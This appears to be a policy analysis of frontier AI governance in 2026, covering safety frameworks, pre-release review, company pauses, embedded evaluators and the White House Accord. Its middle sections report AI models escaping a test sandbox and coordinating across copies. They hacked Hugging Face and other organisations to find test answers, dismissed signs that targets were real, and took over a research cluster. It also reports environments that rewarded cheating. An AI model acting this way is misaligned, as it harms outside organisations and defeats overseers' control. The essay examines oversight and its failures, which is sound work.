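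Mythos Preview was also hard to assess under the procedures that did apply. It got top marks on many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so the company had to rely more on staff opinions and on trends in earlier results. Anthropic found oversights late in the evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model. The model's progress was faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic judged that this was not due to AI speeding up research, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

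Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading of "significantly help", Mythos Preview and many other models already met the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, because they make people more productive. It instead read the phrase to mean help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May. The narrower reading may well be more sensible, but Panke and Petersohn would also expect a vague norm to survive this way, by covering fewer cases.

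Anthropic did add one internal safeguard. For the first time, it checked whether a model might damage internal systems before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed the 24-hour check, and internal use began on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the safety policy took effect.

In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Within about two months, Anthropic had thus moved from restricting the first Mythos to offering different versions of its successor to different customers. This kept most of the new model's commercial value while restricting its most dangerous uses, so it was much easier to sustain than a pause.

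### Voluntary review before release

The US government responded to the new hacking abilities on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that his administration had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

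The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

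The order's text places this review before even a limited release like Project Glasswing, though some reports described it as a review before public release. Under the scheme, the government could have examined Mythos Preview before Amazon or Microsoft received it.

The order doesn't name any participants, but the leading developers had already agreed to something similar. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order*, a reposted news article, says in May Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in accepting pre-release review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted that the new scheme might build on CAISI's evaluations.

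The order doesn't penalise developers that refuse to take part, and the text says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer that takes part can still release its model after an alarming test result. The 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still comply. TechYes, citing the New York Times, reports that the earlier draft asked for 14 to 90 days, and the law firm Pillsbury mentions reports that officials edited the order to meet industry concerns.

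The order is better protected against drift than a fixed compute threshold because the NSA can change its tests as models improve without a vote in Congress. But the tests are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has made them stricter or looser. The scheme also has to be self-enforcing. Developers may value the government's goodwill and its experts' knowledge of attackers enough to grant a few weeks' access, but probably not enough to accept a long delay if officials asked for one during a close race.

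### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* the same month and argued that the order should go further by requiring testing and letting the government block releases. He said he hadn't asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

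Anthropic had supported transparency laws first so that legislators could write targeted rules once they had evidence. Amodei argued that Mythos Preview was that evidence. His argument resembles an if-then commitment for lawmakers, except that no legislature had ever agreed to write the rules when the evidence arrived.

Amodei compares the system he wants to how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations that do it. Developers would also have to meet security standards and report serious incidents promptly. He thinks stricter measures may be necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but he doesn't want to legislate for that yet.

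Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first accusation, of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, has some basis. A developer with a large evaluation team can afford compulsory tests more easily than a newcomer can, and Anthropic said it would put substantial money behind its proposals. If private firms did the testing, they would depend on a few large developers for most of their work.

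Amodei's proposal partly answers this charge, since a company that can pay for a training run above his compute threshold can probably pay for a test. His limits on the government's blocking power seem meant more to stop politicians from abusing it than to stop companies from writing the rules. The best reply is that Anthropic would have been among the first companies subject to that power, since its own model had prompted the proposal. Whatever Anthropic's motives, whether the tests would reduce risk depends on who sets the standard for passing and how often they update it, and capture would do the most damage there.

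A more practical problem emerged in July. Several models had broken into outside organisations' systems while developers were running the kind of cybersecurity test that Amodei wanted to make compulsory.

### Tests that reached the outside world

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a very difficult test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Copies of the model that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, reached the internet and looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a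 limited amount of private data, and no human had told them to do any of this.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

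The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that the test environment, which belonged to an outside partner, was not connected to the internet, but because of a misunderstanding it was.

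The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging, but accepted that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

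On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the testers had deliberately provided internet access. They found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Both developers had safeguards that could have prevented or shortened these incidents, but most of them didn't cover the tests.

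| Procedure | Did it cover the tests? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards for released models | No | In later experiments, some of them cut attempts to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
| OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning | No | OpenAI says its August system would have alerted staff over a day before the breach |
| OpenAI's isolated environment | Yes | The models got around it |
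| OpenAI's incident response | Yes | One team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling a related problem in July didn't grasp their extent |
| Anthropic's safeguards for released models | No | Anthropic says they would have blocked the behaviour |
| Anthropic's isolated environment | Yes | It had an open internet connection |
| Anthropic's transcript reviews | Only a sample, after the tests | They missed incidents going back to April |

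The companies' claims about what would have worked come from their own retrospective tests, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even so, the strongest protections clearly applied to products, because developers had mostly assumed that danger starts when customers get a model. If-then commitments have the same weakness. A developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, so the most dangerous tests take place before the threshold's safeguards apply. Compulsory testing would create more of these tests and need its own rules for containing them.

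OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to investigate how its models had behaved. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May or the days before 19 July when agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why it responded so late. To its credit, OpenAI was fairly frank, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its account of the missed warnings from the company's own technical report.

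The companies disclosed the incidents quickly once they knew what had happened, but discovering them took longer. OpenAI published a day after it made the connection, and Anthropic six days after it identified its incidents. Both were well within the 15 days that California allows for incidents its law covers, though the law may not have covered these. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no reason to look for incidents. Anthropic found an intrusion from April only because a competitor's announcement prompted it to search, and the two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

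Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it described them as both, because the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. That is worrying for any agreement that relies on such audits, whoever carries them out.

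### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused several kinds of work. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Developer | What stopped | Start or announcement | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the July incident | Case by case |
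| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Announced 7 August | Case by case; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Announced 18 August | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | 23 July | Internal ones first; external ones by 31 August |
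| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | After the incidents | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |

Nolan (2026) in Fortune described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause in advanced training. Neither company stopped all its training, and Anthropic paused training only in certain environments, which are simulated tasks used to train a model.

Anthropic had already slowed down in the spring for other reasons. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was creating training environments faster than its staff could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month. It had flagged more than 10% of them, and it reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped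 developing most new product features. This was arguably a larger sacrifice than the August pause, and Anthropic made it without a public incident or a crossed threshold.

### Did the frameworks cause the pauses?

OpenAI's response to Astra is the clearest application of an existing framework. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it cited its Preparedness Framework, announced stricter controls and paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet them. As Anthropic had done with ASL-3, OpenAI treated uncertainty about a threshold as a reason to act. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

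It is harder to judge whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It let some work on Astra continue under the new controls. This was consistent with the promise if those controls were adequate, but OpenAI wrote them, judged them adequate and decided which work met them. Less than four weeks after its first warning, OpenAI also judged the safeguards sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

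The framework didn't require the first pause after the Hugging Face incident. The research model responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the framework requires safeguards for a High model only before release. Astra wasn't involved in the incident. OpenAI gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the two-week training pause. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

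Anthropic's pauses were new decisions, because it had removed its pause commitment in February, and its August account of the pauses cites failures of security and alignment but no threshold in its policy. Its most visible acts of restraint in these months, the pauses and the Mythos restriction, therefore all happened outside the rules it had written for the purpose. This makes Holden Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0 look somewhat better, because a company without a binding promise did stop some work when it saw a problem. But Anthropic was also free to decide how much work to stop and when the problem was solved.

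The pauses also required less sacrifice than the ones the 2023 policy had contemplated. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. If progress on Epoch AI's index runs at about 14 points a year, a two-week delay loses roughly half a point, and some of OpenAI's other research continued in the meantime. The new monitoring may be a larger burden in the long run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, and a competitor that skips it avoids that continuing expense.

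OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and another escape would have exposed it to lawsuits and regulation. In terms of the earlier model, the gain from continuing was small and the possible loss fell largely on the company. The summer's events therefore show that developers will pause briefly to fix a danger to themselves, but are much weaker evidence that they would stop for a year to protect everyone else.

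### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies responded with a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for greater coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic reported that many of its staff and some of its senior leaders had signed. The company said that a single developer can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and that it had done so that summer, but that pacing the whole field requires coordination between companies and governments.

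Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Legality matters because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement between AI developers to slow down could look much like the cartels in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Government involvement could help with the legal problem, but verification would be harder. The public knew the length and scope of the August pauses only from the two companies that had paused, and neither had described any way for the other to check. That may not matter much for two weeks, when there is little to gain by cheating, but a six-month pause would give each developer far more reason to suspect that its rivals were still training.

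## Calls to slow down and the White House Accord, September to December 2026

On 12 September, less than two weeks after Anthropic described its summer pauses, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could go after targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

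Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that current models gave researchers plenty to study. If slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it well, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders should confirm that they had.

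His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally risky. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and had not yet promised to slow down.

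### Endorsements without terms

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading developers responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. The Indian Express reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined President Trump in opposing a slowdown.

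OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed an idea without saying what their companies would do, so they had made no specific promise to break. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

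### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In mid-October, Anthropic acted on its promise by giving six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can speak to the six as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

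According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR can also publish without permission, and it has employee-like access. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

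These terms are better than those of METR's 11-week study of research speed, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the study shows why access is useful, because METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much progress was accelerating, which a reader of that report could not have discovered. METR complained that the redactions made the public rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

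thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verification and secrecy. Excluding model architecture is a fairly small concession to secrecy. It could still matter if a change in architecture was what made a new model hard to monitor.

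Staffing is probably a bigger limitation. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand, who owns another security company, hoped it would become standard. A small team may be most useful for checking specific facts, such as whether a training run began when the company said it did.

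### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Amodei's essay did not prompt the delay. OpenAI later said it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

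OpenAI does not appear to have announced when this pause ended. It had presumably resumed some of the work by November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, because it would have had to evaluate the model to rate it. Outsiders have to take the length and scope of this pause largely on trust, as with the August pauses.

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Withholding a nearly finished product is a more convincing sacrifice than delaying a training run, because the company has already spent most of the money and outsiders can see that the product hasn't been released. But OpenAI was selling a newer Astra by November, so it may have lost only weeks of sales.

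### What the Accord requires

President Trump opposed a slowdown but was willing to endorse safety checks. On 29 September, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new official term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for implementing these layers, according to CNA (2026).

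| Layer | What each company promised | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
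| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer improves on most company frameworks by covering training as well as deployment, which matters because the summer's incidents happened before release. However, each company writes its own minimum standards, the Accord sets no capability threshold, and none of its four layers includes a promise to withhold a model while the company fixes a problem.

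Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the second layer may change little. It would matter more at a company whose safety staff had no authority to get problems fixed.

The third layer has the largest gap. Business Standard points out that the Accord provides for no common auditor or test method. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour a lenient one. Two auditors could also apply different tests and both report that the controls worked. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment from developers, although developers give it model access and free computing. Few other organisations could work on those terms for six companies at once. California has recently passed laws to validate AI auditors, which may help.

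The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a common test themselves. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Agreeing on how to audit models would carry less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to build them. The Accord therefore helps the first step of Amodei's plan more than the second.

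The board committee could be the most powerful layer, since directors can overrule a chief executive. But directors also have duties to shareholders, and the public may never see the reports because they go to the board.

The Accord provides no penalty for breaking these promises, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, and it gives no criteria for when. A company could delay legislation for years by arguing that the voluntary system was working.

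The dates agreed in December still improve on the White House pledges of 2023. In February, journalists will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and when its committee meets, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the answers would show only that the structures exist, because a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

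A promise with no penalty of its own can still have legal force if a company uses it to win customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

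The FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including some that had no legal duty to make those promises. The closest equivalent under the Accord would be a developer that told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had examined them. That is a specific factual claim, and a business choosing an AI supplier might well rely on it.

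Most of the Accord would be harder to enforce this way. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the promise in its marketing, because a document signed at the White House is not an advertisement. "Working properly" is vague enough for a company to defend almost any controls. The people most at risk from an escaped agent may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, suffered an intrusion that was not caused by its believing a claim about OpenAI's safeguards. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices that cause substantial injury without deceiving anyone, but it would then have to prove the injury, and the Accord would add little to its case.

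The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order, and it can then fine the company for violating that order. For example, in 2012 Facebook settled a case over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. With a similar seven-year delay, an AI developer could replace its models many times before it faced a serious penalty.

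The administration would also have to want to bring a case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. He would know the Accord well, but he would be suing over an arrangement that the president had praised as self-policing. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer-protection laws and have less reason to avoid suing.

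Even a determined FTC could hold companies to the Accord only while they claimed to follow it. A company that openly withdrew would no longer be making that claim, so it would not deceive later customers. Consumer law can therefore discourage companies from quietly breaking the terms, but it cannot stop them from openly retreating, as Anthropic did from its pause commitment in February.

### Six weeks and 14 days

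On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further than he had in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. Anthropic also announced several restrictions on itself.

Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security work is not far enough along by January. The company had moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.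 It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, close to the two-point gap that Lee reported between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Anthropic probably won't fall behind by that much, since it can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

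The delay only partly meets thezvi's test of an extended pause at significant cost, because six weeks is short and nobody outside Anthropic has put a figure on the cost. It is still better evidence in Anthropic's favor than the August pauses, because it was longer and the company wasn't responding to an accident.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from running away.

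A simple calculation shows how much effect such a rule might have. Suppose a developer finishes a new internal model every six weeks. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, which implies roughly that rate. Suppose also that each model makes research a fixed percentage faster than the previous model did, and that researchers use the best older model while they wait.

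| Extra research speed from each new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% slower | 13% slower | 18% slower |
| 50% | 11% slower | 43% slower | 58% slower |

Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period would barely slow research if each model is only slightly more useful than the last. It would slow research more as AI contributes more to the work, so the rule tightens when self-improvement speeds up, whereas a fixed compute threshold gets looser. The waiting period should therefore resist drift better than most AI rules. This calculation overstates the effect somewhat, because slower research would space the models further apart and the wait would then take up a smaller share of each cycle.

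The definitions are the weak point, because someone has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether a project counts as safety or capability research. A tool that helps researchers find errors in training code could serve either purpose. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge where safety work ends, but that he names nobody to check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model. METR's embedded team could do this now if Anthropic kept such a log.

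### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

OpenAI published its own essay the same day, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They think that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The second principle would require a developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to oversee, according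 to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

The second principle is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that more cautious developers aren't at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Green and Porter's cartel members similarly couldn't tell whether their rivals were keeping to the agreement.

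OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words of a test passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N as it reaches each one, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

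Publishing perplexity would show rivals how fast OpenAI was advancing without revealing its methods, so it avoids much of the secrecy problem that affected METR's report. But scores are comparable only if companies use the same test text, keep it out of their training data, and either split words into pieces the same way or correct for the difference. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far better at carrying out tasks, including cyberattacks, without improving its predictions of text. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore be likely to allow more capable models over time. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to cover most of the dangerous abilities.

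Tech Trenches objects that the essay contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Altman himself called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal. So far, the decision to publish perplexity is the only part that outsiders can hold OpenAI to.

### Shareholders and rivals

Anthropic announced its restrictions 11 days after its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It had raised $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches, and its new shareholders expect a return. The shares had briefly fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before the essay, then rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning it appeared. MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

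Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so this is the best public evidence that the delay was real. The warning also gave Anthropic some legal protection, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to complain if safety measures cost them money.

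Anthropic delayed pretraining at a fairly cheap time, because the delay affects products that would have gone on sale months later and the company kept releasing models in the meantime. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. The pause in general releases could cost more because it affects current sales. It is due to last until Anthropic can detect misuse better, but the company decides when detection has improved enough.

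Google did not slow its releases. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last one ranked first on an index of coding ability. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google had broken no promise, since Hassabis had endorsed only a direction, but its releases meant that other developers would lose more ground by waiting.

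Amodei's answer to this pressure is what he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After hearing this a few times, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint attracts staff even though it loses sales, which makes restraint easier to sustain. thezvi likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get a job there, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits value.

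The evidence for the theory from the autumn is mixed. OpenAI quickly matched the promise to admit evaluators, which takes little effort and may help with recruitment. By early December no rival had publicly matched the 14-day wait, though they'd only had a few days to consider it.

### Capture, China and the option to restart

Critics of the November essay again raised the charge of regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. He and Tech Trenches also argued that large companies could afford to comply with such rules more easily than newcomers.

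Like Amodei's June proposal, the new one would spare most start-ups, because it covers only developers at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to make these requests. Anthropic has also partly met Sacks' dare by delaying a training run before any law required it.

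The charge is harder to dismiss because of a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model. The department would have had to ask a federal judge, and could have done so only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have preempted some state safety rules, though an Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise that part. Anthropic may simply have wanted a bill that could pass, but it was still asking Congress for noticeably less than Amodei asks for in his essays.

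The objection about China is harder to answer because Amodei accepts much of it. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers will overtake them. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He had hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, so a slowdown by democracies alone probably can't give him all that time. He would need an agreement with China, or export controls on advanced chips that lengthened the lead.

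He supports both, and thezvi reports that he backs three bills on chips. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, partly because a follower might not push the frontier much further once it had caught up. A six-week delay uses at most about a quarter of a six-month lead, so competition with China is a much weaker objection to what Anthropic has done so far than to a long pause.

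Another objection is that Anthropic can reverse everything it has announced. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company could also drop the 14-day rule. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and presents the voluntary measures as first steps towards a law.

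METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, so it is too strong to say that nobody can check the delay. They could report whether pretraining started in January and whether Anthropic had finished the security work it gave as the reason for waiting, but they can't make it wait longer. If pretraining is late again, METR may also be able to tell the public whether Anthropic was still improving its safeguards or had fallen behind schedule.

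## Models and experiments on restraint in an AI race, 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic has put off its next training run by weeks. During a pause of a year or more, the parties would keep buying chips, so one that broke the agreement in its second year could move much faster than one that broke it in the first month. The older models of cartels and war leave out this problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a pause could last under these conditions.

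### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's parties are two countries. The follower is six months behind the leader, and both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. A follower that cheats advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, a process called diffusion. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, G the capability gap, and δ the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the follower catches a stationary leader after

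ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months

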